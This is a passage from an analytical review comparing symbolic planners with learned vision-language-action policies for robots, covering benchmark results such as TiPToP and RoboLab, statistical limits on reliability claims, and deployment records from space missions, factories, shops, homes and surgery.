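All three predictions are close, so much of the three-block gap may come from how reliably each system picks up and puts down a single block rather than from planning. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute π0's failures mainly to imprecise movement. The policy often tried again after missing a grasp but kept failing to reach the right position.

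The close match is partly coincidence, though, because the moves were not independent. Many of π0's games failed within the first two moves, and most of those that got further went on to finish. The average progress figures imply that the failed games completed an average of about 3.3 of the 14 sub-tasks (seven picks and seven placements). If each move had an independent 87% chance of success, they would have completed about five. The starting arrangement or the first movement seems to have determined the outcome of many games, perhaps depending on how closely it resembled a path that π0 had learned.

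For four blocks, the formula predicts that π0 would complete 12% of games (0.87¹⁵), or about six in 50, but π0 completed none. It kept moving the first block to the right-hand area, which is correct with three blocks, but with four the first block should go to the middle. This failure to work out the right sequence is the study's best evidence for explicit symbols. The neuro-symbolic system had no complete game of any size to memorise, yet it completed 78% of four-block games, not far below the 86% that its single-move rate predicts.

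The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed the study in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, writing that VLAs work fine on small versions of the puzzle and break down on larger ones. He is right about the larger versions, but the 34% success rate on the small version is low, and that has more to do with grasping than with reasoning. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* quotes Matthias Scheutz, one of the researchers, as saying that rules limit the amount of trial and error during learning. That may be true of robots that learn by trial and error, but both systems in this experiment learned by copying demonstrations.

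### Why an optimal plan did not help π0

The strangest result in the table is that the version of π0 given an optimal plan completed 0% of games, fewer than the version given no plan.

Its failure to complete any of the 50 games is not surprising given its success rate on single moves. With a 3% chance of completing each game, it would fail all 50 about a quarter of the time. The commands lowered success on single moves from 87% to 59.6%, and that drop needs explaining.

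Duggan and colleagues did not expect this, because π0's developers had found that breaking a task into steps helped. They checked that the plans were valid and used only commands from the training data. They tentatively suggest that the policy became less precise because a command such as "Pick the green block" covers many different movements, depending on where the block is. The whole-game version could partly memorise a single long movement.

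Two details suggest that the policy also had trouble following commands. Many of its three-block games ended at the third or fifth sub-task, when the robot had just put one block down and failed to pick up the next. In the four-block game, the policy received the correct command to put the first block in the middle but carried it to the right. It completed that step only when it happened to drop the block while passing the middle. A better plan would not help when the policy fails to follow a correct command. π0.5 had similar trouble in the Atomic Policy experiments, where giving it one instruction per stage lowered its success on the drawer task.

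Duggan and colleagues also asked three vision-language models to write the plans. GPT-5 wrote an optimal plan in 84% of 50 attempts and an invalid one in the rest. The other two, both small open models, never wrote a valid plan. The researchers conclude that such models are not reliable planners. This is fair for the small models, but the strongest language models now solve much longer puzzles without an invalid move.

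### Differences that favoured the neuro-symbolic system

π0 is no longer a current model. On RoboLab, a simulated benchmark from NVIDIA, π0 completes 5.0% of tasks and π0.5 completes 28.0%. If a newer policy could make 99% of single moves, it might complete about as many three-block games as the neuro-symbolic system did. It would not necessarily do any better with four blocks, because π0's problem there was the choice of move.

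A training setting may also have hurt π0's performance. By default, Physical Intelligence's fine-tuning script converts absolute target positions into relative movements. The researchers' data already consisted of relative movements, so this step should have been off, but they left it on to stay consistent with the released code. They disclose this in a footnote. They say that switching the step off did not qualitatively change the trends, but they don't give the figures, which would be useful because imprecise movement caused most of π0's failures.

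The neuro-symbolic system also had help with vision. The researchers trained an object detector, YOLOv8, to find the blocks and a second small model to estimate their 3D positions. π0 used the same two cameras but had to learn to locate the blocks from the game demonstrations. Training a detector for the objects in a task is sensible, but it means that comparing 50 demonstrations with 300 doesn't fully describe what each system learned from.

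The two systems also received different information about the rules. The stacking demonstrations came with links showing which arrangements could follow which, whereas π0 had to infer the rule about larger and smaller blocks from example games. These differences probably explain part of the three-block gap. They explain the four-block result less well, because the second copy of π0 didn't need the rules and still put the first block in the wrong place.

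### How TiPToP works

TiPToP, from MIT and the University of Pennsylvania, handles ordinary objects such as snacks, toys and coffee pods. Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, describe it as a task and motion planning system built from existing models, with no training on robot demonstrations. Their main example is the instruction "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", on a table where a soda can blocks one of the packets. The robot goes through three stages:

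1. Perception. A camera on the robot's wrist takes one stereo pair of images. One network estimates depth from them and another proposes grasps. Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 labels the objects and turns the instruction into a symbolic goal, with one packet on each tray. Software then gives each object a rough solid shape by wrapping its visible points in a convex hull, which has no hollows.
2. Planning. A symbolic planner lists possible sequences of actions. Some go straight for the crackers, and some move the can first. For each sequence, the software tries many combinations of grasps, placements and arm positions at once, and adjusts them to remove collisions. The can blocks every grasp on one packet, so the direct sequences fail and the planner settles on one that moves the can.
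3. Execution. The arm follows the planned path to within about 5 millimetres. It runs open loop, so it carries on even if a packet slips out of the gripper.

The opponent was π0.5-DROID, a version of π0.5 fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations from DROID, a dataset recorded on the same kind of robot. It runs closed loop. Each system had 165 trials across 28 scenes:

| Type of scene | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
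|---|---|---|
| Simple: one object to move, no clutter | 22 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
| Distractor: other objects on the table | 27 of 45 | 12 of 45 |
| Semantic: the instruction needs interpreting, as in "the largest toy" | 26 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Multi-step: several dependent actions | 23 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| All scenes | 98 of 165 (59%) | 55 of 165 (33%) |

π0.5-DROID was slightly ahead on simple scenes, where most of the difficulty is in the movement. It put a banana in a bin nine times out of ten, and TiPToP never managed it, because a convex hull fills in the banana's curve. It also moved two red cubes to a plate in all five trials, compared with one for TiPToP, which could not retry after a slipped grasp.

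TiPToP led by 48 successes across the three harder categories, and 31 of those came from the distractor and semantic scenes. This part of its lead is probably due more to Gemini than to the planner, because many of these scenes involve moving a single object, and the main difficulty is identifying it. A learned policy with a better language model, or with a marker on the target object, might close much of this gap without a planner.

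The trial notes in TiPToP's *Evaluation Overview* support this reading. π0.5-DROID sometimes sat idle, put coffee pods in a mug instead of on the tray, or threw the crackers off the table. The scoring was sometimes generous to it, as in one trial that counted as a success although the robot had put a medicine box and a strawberry on the tray before the crackers. TiPToP made different mistakes. In one trial, Gemini mistook a beaker for the cable the robot was supposed to move. In another, the planner's model did not include a cable that was on the table, which caused a collision with the cup.

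### Who ran the trials

TiPToP's lead depended on where the trials took place:

| Setting | Scenes | TiPToP | π0.5-DROID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 5 | 28 of 50 (56%) | 19 of 50 (38%) |
| Developers' robot at MIT | 8 | 28 of 40 (70%) | 9 of 40 (23%) |
| External team's robot at Pennsylvania | 15 | 42 of 75 (56%) | 27 of 75 (36%) |

The external team did not help develop TiPToP, but its members co-authored the paper, so they are less independent than "external" suggests. TiPToP still had a clear lead on their robot, 20 percentage points compared with 48 at MIT.

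TiPToP's lead may have been smaller at Pennsylvania because the scenes were different, rather than because of bias at MIT. Five of the eight MIT scenes were multi-step, compared with one of the 15 at Pennsylvania. In the Pennsylvania scene, which involved placing AirPods in a cup, π0.5-DROID succeeded in three of five trials and TiPToP in one. The evidence that TiPToP is better at multi-step tasks therefore comes almost entirely from its developers' robot and one simulated scene. TiPToP succeeded in 13 of 25 trials on the robot, compared with 3 for π0.5-DROID, and in 9 of 10 in the simulated scene, compared with none.

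The Pennsylvania result is also less certain than one might expect from 75 trials, because they covered only 15 scenes, with five trials each. TiPToP did better in ten scenes and π0.5-DROID in four, and neither succeeded in the remaining one. A sign test that counts each scene once gives p = 0.18.

Time limits also varied. π0.5-DROID had 120 seconds per trial at MIT, 60 seconds in simulation, and 800 control steps at Pennsylvania, or about 53 seconds at its normal rate. Shen and colleagues call these limits generous, which they were for short tasks, but the policy's one success at packing three coffee pods at MIT took 53.4 seconds. A longer limit in simulation might have helped the policy a little, although it completed only 24% of the task on average in the multi-step scene there.

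### Where TiPToP fails

Shen and colleagues ran another 173 trials to find out what goes wrong, and traced each of the 55 failures to one part of the system:

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Missed or unstable grasp | 31 |
| Wrong estimate of an object's shape | 13 |
| Gemini misidentified or mislocated an object | 6 |
| No plan found in time | 5 |

The planner itself caused only five failures in 173 trials, but 122 of those trials involved moving just one object, so most of them required little planning.

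The grasp failures happened because the robot runs open loop. Recovering from all 31 would have raised its success rate from 68% to 86%, but the real gain would be smaller, since some objects would roll out of reach or slip again. The researchers suggest repeating the perception and planning stages after each object, a fairly simple change. "We don't see planning and learning as competing," Shen told MIT, and the researchers also suggest using learned policies as skills inside TiPToP for jobs such as opening drawers and folding cloth.

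### Results against newer policies

MolmoSpaces, a simulated household benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI, allows a comparison with more recent models. Shen and colleagues ran TiPToP on all nine of its tasks that involve picking up or placing objects, with 1,000 episodes per task. TiPToP averaged 46.1%, while MolmoBot, a learned policy trained on data from the benchmark's own family of simulators, scored 60.1%.

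Among systems without that advantage, TiPToP came first, but its lead has shrunk quickly. In May 2026, *Achieving SOTA on the MolmoSpaces benchmark with Inference-Time Search* (Kumar, 2026) reported that TiPToP had scored nearly twice as high as the next-best system. In the current version of the paper, a new VLA, WALL-OSS-0.5, is less than five points behind, at 41.3%. It beats TiPToP at simply picking up objects, by 73.8% to 68.7%, but TiPToP does better when the instructions are more complicated. On placing one object next to another, TiPToP scored 38.0% and beat every learned policy, including MolmoBot.

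π0.5-DROID scored 13.6% on the same benchmark, about a third of WALL-OSS-0.5's result. TiPToP's win in the 165 trials is therefore weak evidence about how it would do against the best policies of 2026.

The MolmoSpaces comparison was also slightly uneven. TiPToP received exact depth measurements from the simulator, which a real camera cannot provide. Other systems used several camera views, while TiPToP used only the wrist camera. The comparison excluded the benchmark's opening and closing tasks because TiPToP has no skills for them.

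RoboLab includes planners other than TiPToP. Yang, Dagli and colleagues, in *RoboLab*, describe 120 simulated tasks for policies that have trained only on real-world data, such as sorting tools into a bin or stacking blocks in a given order. The leaderboard that NVIDIA publishes had these results, among others, in December 2026:

| System | Type | All tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 79.1% |
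| BiMind v0.5 | VLA | 49.2% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 46.2% | 40.0% |
| Cosmic | Task and motion planner with pretrained models | 42.3% | 31.8% |
| Phoenix | Task and motion planner with pretrained models | 34.4% | 22.9% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| π0 | VLA | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Both planners beat π0.5, as TiPToP did, but the best newer policies beat both planners. The planners' scores also do not hold up unusually well as tasks get harder. Cosmic loses about 15 points between simple and complex tasks, while Praxis-1 loses only 7. On counting and spatial-relation tasks, where explicit symbols ought to help, Cosmic scored 39.0% and BiMind v0.5 58.6%.

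The planners had the advantage of depth images, which the VLAs and world action models in the table did not receive. But Cosmic was handicapped by its size, with only about 350 million parameters compared with 8 billion for BiMind v0.5. It also needs less memory, 10 GB rather than 30 GB, so it might be the better choice for a robot with a small onboard computer despite its lower score.

AMP1's result is the most striking, and the hardest to credit to either planners or end-to-end policies. NVIDIA classes it as an agentic language model, but that label doesn't indicate how much conventional planning software it uses. AMP1 is not an isolated case, since GPT-6 Astra also did well when it directly controlled a simulated robot in the Atomic Policy experiments.

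RoboLab's tasks average only 2.02 sub-tasks, so its leaderboard is a poor guide to jobs with dozens of steps. RoboArena, where people test policies on real robot arms, is also a poor guide to such jobs. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that RoboArena's tasks are largely pick and place, and that VLAs and world action models completely dominate its leaderboard. It also notes that RoboArena has few evaluators for the number of policies, which makes some rankings uncertain.

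### What a fair comparison would hold equal

None of these tests isolates the effect of planning, because the systems differ in too many other ways:

| Condition | Duggan and colleagues | Shen and colleagues, 165 trials | Yang and colleagues, leaderboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | Same cameras, but one side had a trained detector | Different camera views | Planners also had depth |
| Task information | Linked demonstrations against full games | Same instruction | Same instruction |
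| Movement skills | Different | Different | Different |
| Learned policy | From 2024 | From 2025 | Includes newer models |
| Task length | 7 or 15 moves | Mostly a few objects at most | About two sub-tasks |

The most informative experiment would keep the skills the same and change only what chooses them. A symbolic planner, a language model and a learned high-level policy could each direct the same set of skills, with the same cameras and the same chance to retry. The FetchIt! comparison of DIARC with custom software worked this way, but the task was too easy to show a difference between the two systems. The Tufts study came close by giving π0 a plan, but the researchers had fine-tuned that copy on different instructions, so the plan was not the only difference.

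Researchers should report success on both single steps and whole tasks, for tasks of several lengths. Comparing the two would help show whether a system needs better planning or better grasping.

It would be fairer to let each method use what it normally uses and to publish everything that went into it, including labelled images, hand-written operators, engineering time and the original training of any large model. Requiring equal amounts of training data would be wrong because needing few demonstrations is one of a planner's main advantages, just as needing no operators is one of an end-to-end policy's.

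Each system should be current and set up by people who know it well. Someone else should choose the tasks and run the trials, and some tasks should include rules that change or objects that slip. The number of trials matters too, especially as success rates rise. Five trials per scene can reveal a large difference, but distinguishing a 95% success rate from a 90% one takes more than 400 trials of each robot.

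## Reliability records of deployed robots

Deployment records are often worse evidence of reliability than laboratory comparisons, because the company selling the robot usually decides what to count and has no duty to publish poor results. This is so even though deployments can cover far more work. None of the laboratory comparisons ran a physical robot for more than a few hundred trials, and a warehouse robot can do that much work in a morning.

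### Reading a deployment figure

Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of failures and the amount of work done, but companies publish the amount of work much more readily. If a company reports only that a robot has loaded 90,000 parts, readers can't tell whether it dropped 90 or 9,000.

Interventions are harder to interpret because operators define them differently. One company may count only a technician's visits to the robot, while another counts every remote correction. Some robots also ask for help by design. The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University, which planned their own errands and drove more than 1,000 kilometres through office buildings, had no arms, so they asked passers-by to press the lift buttons. Counting each request as a failure would understate the CoBots' reliability, but they could not have travelled between floors in an empty building.

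A video of a successful run doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reports Figure's claim that its filmed four-minute dishwasher run was the longest and most complex task a humanoid had completed autonomously.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a robot completes n trials without a failure. Its true failure rate p could still be above zero, and the usual way to bound it is to ask how high p could be before a clean record became very unlikely, with a probability of 5%:

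```
(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n
```

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 100 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%.

At Safety Integrity Level 2, IEC 61508 limits dangerous failures to one per million hours. To support that rate by testing alone, engineers would need about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. This would take 342 years with one robot running day and night, or 125 days with a fleet of 1,000. If the fleet had one dangerous failure in that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

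Even this calculation is optimistic, because it treats every hour as independent. All 1,000 copies of a policy tend to fail in the same situations, and a fleet working in similar warehouses may never encounter one of them. Strictly, the count also restarts whenever the software changes. Physical Intelligence went from π0.6 to π0.7 within months, so no single version is likely to accumulate three million hours. This is one reason to give the safety function to a simple scanner and controller that engineers can analyse in advance. Task success requires much less testing. A shop owner who can tolerate one spilled coffee in 100 needs only about 300 coffees served without a spill.

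### Planners in space

The Autonomous Sciencecraft probably has the longest field record of any planner that sets its own schedule. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) installed it on the Earth Observing-1 satellite a few years after the Remote Agent experiment. The satellite photographed volcanoes, floods and ice, and onboard software examined each image for signs of change, such as the heat of an eruption. If the software found any, it added a goal to photograph the place again. A planner named CASPER then fitted the new observation into the schedule, dropping less important ones if necessary, and a separate executive program turned the schedule into commands.

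The software became the satellite's normal way of operating in late 2004 and stayed in use until the mission ended in March 2017. The team credited it with saving more than a million dollars a year in operating costs. They also published an account of its anomalies in 2005. Even twelve years without a failure, about 105,000 hours, would only have shown that the failure rate was below one in 35,000 hours.

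That account also explains why a planning mistake was unlikely to destroy the satellite. An instrument could overheat if it stayed on too long, so four layers guarded against it. People on the ground checked that each "on" command had an "off" command soon after it. CASPER's model included the two commands only as a pair. The executive had a rule that switched off an instrument after too long, and the satellite's original fault protection would do the same if the other layers failed. The twelve-year record therefore reflects the reliability of the whole arrangement and is weaker evidence of how often CASPER itself was right.

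The Perseverance rover began using an onboard planner on Mars in 2023. Without one, people on Earth have to give each activity a fixed slot long enough for the slowest case, and the rover waits if it finishes early. The planner takes activities in order of priority and places each one where time and energy allow, without reconsidering earlier choices. This search is very limited, but it is predictable and suits a slow computer. Before the planner went into use, Vandi Verma and colleagues forecast that it would cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some campaigns in 25% fewer Martian days.

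The same researchers reported measurements of the rover's self-driving software, which builds a map of the terrain from camera images and searches for a safe path. In the rover's first Martian year, the software assessed 88% of the 17.7 kilometres the rover drove. The longest stretch without human review was almost 700 metres. Explicit modelling is easier for a rover because it moves slowly, can stop at any time to compute, and has no people in its way.

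In December 2025, JPL tried a language model for part of this work. Anthropic's Claude examined orbital images and slope data and wrote the waypoints that a human planner would normally choose. Engineers ran the resulting commands through a simulation of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables, and made small changes. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December, according to JPL.

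Two successful drives barely constrain the failure rate, since the exact version of the calculation above gives an upper bound of 78%. The arrangement is sensible because the model's output is checked, which is the same idea as pairing a language model with a plan validator. The rover also kept its own hazard avoidance while driving between the waypoints, so a badly placed waypoint would more likely have delayed it by a day than damaged a wheel.

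### Service robots and cognitive architectures

The European STRANDS project deployed wheeled robots in a care home in Vienna and in the offices of a security company in England. The robots patrolled, looked for changes such as open fire doors, guided visitors and gave out information. They scheduled their own tasks and planned their routes using an explicit model of how long each corridor took to cross and how likely the robot was to get through it. Nick Hawes and colleagues reported in 2017 that over four deployments the robots had operated for a combined 104 days and covered 116 kilometres.

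Two measures of reliability are worth copying. The first is how long a system runs before it suffers a failure it can't recover from or needs expert help it didn't request. Either event resets the count to zero. A robot could score well on this measure while sitting idle on its charger, so the second measure is the share of permitted working time that the robot spends on tasks. Few of the companies now deploying humanoids publish either figure.

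The STRANDS robots' 104 days of deployment are good evidence that a planner can keep a mobile robot useful among people. They provide no evidence about grasping, the largest source of failures in the TiPToP trials, because the robots did not pick things up.

No full cognitive architecture appears to have a comparable record on a physical robot. OntoAgent has mainly demonstrations, and DIARC has the 30 runs of its kit-assembly test. The closest record is from a 1997 military simulation, in which Soar programs flew simulated American aircraft on more than 700 missions in 48 hours. This was a severe test of reasoning and coordination, but the simulator told the programs what their radar detected, so they did not have to interpret camera images. The lack of a long record is partly due to funding, since HARMONIC has received less than Figure, but there is still little field data to support claims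 that these architectures are reliable in the field.

### Learned policies doing one job for a day

Physical Intelligence showed three long runs of π∗0.6, the model it trained with Recap. Amin and colleagues describe one robot making espresso drinks from 5:30 in the morning until 11:30 at night, another folding 50 unfamiliar pieces of laundry in a new home, and a third assembling and labelling 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

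All three ran for hours without interruption, but not without mistakes. The flat boxes sometimes stuck together, so the robot picked up several and had to put the extras back, and sometimes it had to refold a box. Recovering from such errors unaided is arguably more useful than never making them in a tidy laboratory. Even 59 good boxes out of 59 would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

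The eighteen-hour run was also a series of separate tasks, each with a horizon of a few minutes. Making a drink is a fairly long task, with grinding, waiting, pouring and wiping down, but each drink starts from roughly the same clean machine, so errors have only a few minutes to accumulate. Most of the factory records below also come from repeated tasks with this kind of reset, so they are weaker evidence about tasks with dozens of dependent steps than their length suggests.

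Customers' results are more informative than a supplier's demonstrations, though the supplier still chooses which results to publish. Physical Intelligence (2026) let two partner companies write about their deployments. Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, ran π0.6 for a full shift at a customer's site with 96.4% autonomy. Remote staff step in when the model has trouble, and Ultra says this keeps thousands of orders correct.

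If the 96.4% is a share of time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. If it is a share of items, then at 150 items an hour a person had to help about once every 11 minutes, which is a very different job for the remote team. Either way, the robot and its human helpers together fill the customer's orders correctly, and the policy alone would do worse.

Weave, the other partner, uses robots to fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Including its data in the model's original training cut remote interventions per load by 50% and runs of two or more missed grasps by 42%. Both versions of the policy did the same job, so the comparison is reasonably good evidence that field data improves reliability there. It does not show how the robots compare with a person folding the same load.

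### Figure's 30 homes

Figure's trials of Helix 2.5 in unfamiliar homes are the best documented of the recent company tests, and the 56% success rate is more credible because it is unflattering. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports 237 successes in 420 trials, with blind evaluation. If the trials were independent, the true rate would probably be between 52% and 61%. But they took place in only 30 homes, with an average of 14 trials in each, and a cramped bedroom would affect every attempt made there, so the real uncertainty is larger.

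According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the tidying task, with no partial credit. A single safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Each task used one fixed version of the model, so the company could not tune it from house to house. If tidying succeeded at the average rate of 56% and each toy were an independent step, the success rate per toy would be about 96%, so scoring by toy would have produced a much higher figure.

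In the trials, which Figure calls "zero-shot", the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, but Figure had already trained them to tidy rooms, make beds and fold towels in other places. Figure's founder, Adcock (2026), wrote accurately that the robots were working in the homes "without any new training". The trials show that known behaviour carries over to new surroundings a little more than half the time, but they do not show that a robot can work out an unfamiliar job.

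Figure also ran the evaluation itself. Adcock posted four hours of footage from the homes, which is much more useful than a highlight reel, but someone outside the company would still need to see all 420 trials to check the count.

### Factories

Before going into homes, Figure tested its robots at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where they placed sheet-metal parts for welding. Sacra's *Figure's Deployment Data Flywheel*, an investor research report, describes an 11-month run with daily ten-hour shifts and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Figure's November 2025 summary reported about 1,250 hours in total. Ten hours every weekday for 11 months would come to roughly 2,400, so the robots cannot have worked full daily shifts for the whole period. The hour and part totals don't show how many parts the robots misplaced or how often someone had to step in.

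Sacra's *figure ai* identifies the electronics in the forearm and wrist as the main reliability lesson from that trial. It reports that Figure used this lesson in redesigning the next robot, and that 40 of the new robots have since gone to the same plant. A broken wrist would stop a robot whether it ran OntoAgent or Helix. For short, familiar factory movements, uptime may depend less on the choice between planning and learning than on the robot's cables.

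Xiaomi publishes success rates for humanoid robots at individual stations in its car factory. TechNode's *Xiaomi updates progress on humanoid robots in auto factory* (2026) gives the company's figures for July 2026. The robots' success rate at loading self-tapping nuts was 98%, up from 90.2% four months earlier and one percentage point below that of human workers. Their success rate was 90% at two newer jobs, sorting side panels for the centre console and folding parts bins for recycling.

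The robot's success rate is only one percentage point below the human one, but its error rate is twice as high. Parolari (2026), in *Xiaomi ha convertido su fábrica de coches eléctricos en una escuela*, gives the line's cycle as 76 seconds and notes that the 98% success rate is for one task and that people still have to intervene. If each cycle is one attempt, the robot makes about 379 attempts in an eight-hour shift. At 98% it would fail seven or eight times, and at 90% about 38 times, so a worker looking after several such robots would have to intervene fairly often.

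In November the company reported a full eight-hour shift at the console-panel station. According to Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026), the company said the robot met the day's production requirement and corrected its own errors. That would be a considerable improvement on 90% four months earlier, unless the robot was still mishandling a tenth of the panels and picking them up again. The number of panels would help settle this, but Xiaomi declined to give it, according to Neely's *Automation exception logs (robotics)* (2026), a consultant's blog post that relies on an industry newsletter. Qué!'s *Los robots humanoides de Xiaomi ya trabajan 8 horas seguidas* (2026) raises doubts about how much autonomy the video of the two robots shows.

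Xiaomi is also testing its model in staff apartments on chains of household tasks that last more than 30 minutes and span three rooms. This is much closer to a long-horizon task than sorting panels for eight hours. Unfortunately, the announcement doesn't include a success rate.

### A day in a shop

AGIBOT, the largest maker of humanoids by number shipped, tested six of its G2 robots in a Shanghai convenience store on 2 and 3 November 2026. The robots served real customers for 24 hours on a live stream, while inspectors deliberately made the work difficult. TechSpot's *Six humanoid robots worked a 24-hour shift at a convenience store* (2026) reports that people asked for sugar-free Coke to see whether a robot would bring the ordinary kind, put obstacles in the way, and shook a container while a robot tried to take food from it.

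The robots completed 1,730 tasks, a figure that 孙 and 游 (2026), in *机器人便利店24小时营业，在真实场景中学习成长*, attribute to the company's own count. The breakdown in Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) shows what went into it:

| Task | Number |
|---|---|
| Greeting or serving a customer at the door | 683 |
| Fetching and handing over goods | 369 |
| Patrolling and restocking shelves | 277 |
| Making coffee | 147 |
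| Clearing tables | 128 |
| Serving hot food | 126 |

Greetings make up 39% of the total. They are a proper part of shop work, but a robot can greet people without any risk of dropping something. The table also doesn't list the number of attempts. An AGIBOT vice president told Gasgoo that the company tracked first-attempt success, recovery time and how often people took over. Those figures would show how reliable the robots were.

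Four of the six robots passed what AGIBOT called their probation. Neely reports instead that four finished the shift, but the other two failed AGIBOT's assessment of their work, which is different from not finishing. The shelf-stocking robot seldom acted on its own initiative and could not keep up with sales. The cleaning robot encountered a full bin during the night, left its planned route and went out of the shop. The hot-food robot passed but sometimes dropped corn cobs.

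The most instructive failure of the shift came when the robot's bin was full and it went out into the street. A full bin is an ordinary event for a cleaner. A symbolic script might have had a step for it, or might equally have had none and left the robot standing still, which would have been better than going into the street. A hard limit on where the robot may go, such as a Simplex monitor enforces, would have kept it inside whatever the rest of its software was doing.

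TechSpot notes that its source did not specify whether individual robots had breaks for charging, maintenance or human help. It is also unclear how typical a publicised day is. Companies shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the research firm Counterpoint cited by Gasgoo. Over 60% went to entertainment, education and data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Shipments have grown very quickly, faster than records of the robots' ordinary work.

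### Surgery

Surgery allows a closer comparison, because Axel Krieger's group at Johns Hopkins University has worked on both kinds of system. The older one, the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), sews two ends of intestine together. It builds a three-dimensional model of the tissue, calculates where each stitch should go, and offers the operator a choice of plans. While sewing, it tracks breathing motion and alerts the operator when the tissue has shifted enough to need a new plan. In 2022, Hamed Saeidi and colleagues reported keyhole operations on four live pigs, which they observed for a week afterward. STAR's stitches were more consistent than those of experienced surgeons, though a person sometimes had to correct the needle's position.

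SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues described in 2025, learned from recorded demonstrations. It performs a sequence of 17 tasks that make up one stage of gallbladder removal, clipping and cutting the duct and artery. Like π0.7, it pairs a high-level policy with a low-level one. The high-level policy can also issue corrections, such as moving one arm slightly to the left, when it detects an error in the movement. The researchers tested it on eight gallbladders from pigs, and it completed the sequence on all eight without human intervention.

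Eight successes out of eight is impressive for a learned policy on a task of that length, but it is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%. The bound would fall to about 2% per task if the 136 individual tasks were counted as independent trials. They are far from independent, however, because the tasks within one gallbladder share the same anatomy.

This is still far from what surgeons achieve. The most feared mistake at this stage is injuring the main bile duct, which happens in about three of every 1,000 keyhole gallbladder removals. To show with 95% confidence that a robot does no worse, its developers would need about 1,000 operations in a row without such an injury. No laboratory can do that many on pig organs, so any realistic route to patients involves surgeons supervising the robot for a long time, with a count of how often they take over.

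SRT-H and STAR did different tasks under different conditions, so SRT-H's perfect score and STAR's need for corrections do not show that learning has overtaken modelling. SRT-H was more autonomous, but it placed clips on organs outside the body, which do not bleed or move with breathing. STAR sewed living tissue, and a person chose its plan. A fairer reading is that the group's first approach, STAR, required engineers to describe one operation in great detail, and its second, SRT-H, required many demonstrations of another.

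### Why the records cannot be ranked

The same difficulty affects every comparison between these deployments:

| Record | What it measures | Setting | Human support | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Sciencecraft | Over 12 years in use | Orbit | Ground team | The team that built it |
| STRANDS | 104 days, 116 km | Care home and offices | Unrequested expert help ended a run | The project's researchers |
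| Ultra with π0.6 | 96.4% autonomy in one shift | Customer's warehouse | Remote staff | Ultra, through its supplier |
| Helix 2.5 | 237 of 420 whole tasks | Unfamiliar homes | Any safety intervention was a failure | Figure |
| Xiaomi | One eight-hour shift | A single factory station | Unclear | Xiaomi |
| AGIBOT | 1,730 completed tasks | Working shop | Unclear | AGIBOT |
| SRT-H | 8 of 8 sequences | Pig organs outside the body | None during the runs | The team that built it |

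Ultra's 96.4% and Figure's 56% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that warehouses have better robots. Ultra's percentage is probably a share of time or items, with people standing by, while Figure's is the share of whole chores completed in strangers' houses. Because people stepped in during Ultra's shift, the entire shift would presumably have counted as one failed trial under Figure's rules.

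These records also reflect a selection effect that better reporting would not remove. Engineers use explicit planners where they can write down the rules, as with a satellite whose instruments and orbit they know precisely. They use learned policies for laundry and bed-making because nobody has modeled cloth well enough. The planners' good records and the learned policies' poor ones are therefore partly due to differences in how hard their tasks are to model. Neither group has much of a record on the other's work, since no planner has spent a day folding shirts for customers and no VLA has run a satellite.

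The effects of failure also differ. When the Autonomous Sciencecraft chose badly, it probably wasted a photograph, and missing a toy in a living room is about as harmless. Misplacing a clip during surgery can harm the patient, so a surgical robot with a lower failure rate than Helix 2.5 could still be much too dangerous to use.

### What incident data leave out

Companies report selectively on their robots' reliability. Regulators' records include failures that nobody would put in a video, but they do not classify robots by how the robots choose their actions.

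The largest collection of records concerns surgical robots. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013 and found 10,624 events linked to robotic surgery, including 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. Nearly all of these robots copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, with no planner or learned policy making the decisions, so the reports are useful for learning how instruments break but contain almost no information about autonomy. The reports vary in quality, and many do not establish whether the robot caused the harm.

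Larry Layne searched US records of fatal workplace injuries from 1992 to 2017 for mentions of robots and found 41 deaths. Most involved traditional stationary robots, often during maintenance. These robots repeat programmed movements and use neither cognitive architectures nor learned policies, and being highly deterministic did not make them safe. The data end before humanoids arrived in factories, and a death rate can't be calculated from the count without knowing how many hours people spent near the robots.

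Road vehicles have the most systematic reporting. Since 2021, the US road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. It separates systems that drive by themselves from those that assist a driver, who remains responsible for driving. A car with a hand-written planner and a car with an end-to-end network therefore go into the same category if neither needs a driver. The public AI Incident Database has a broader scope, but it depends largely on press reports, which cover unusual or fatal incidents more than routine failures such as repeated jams.

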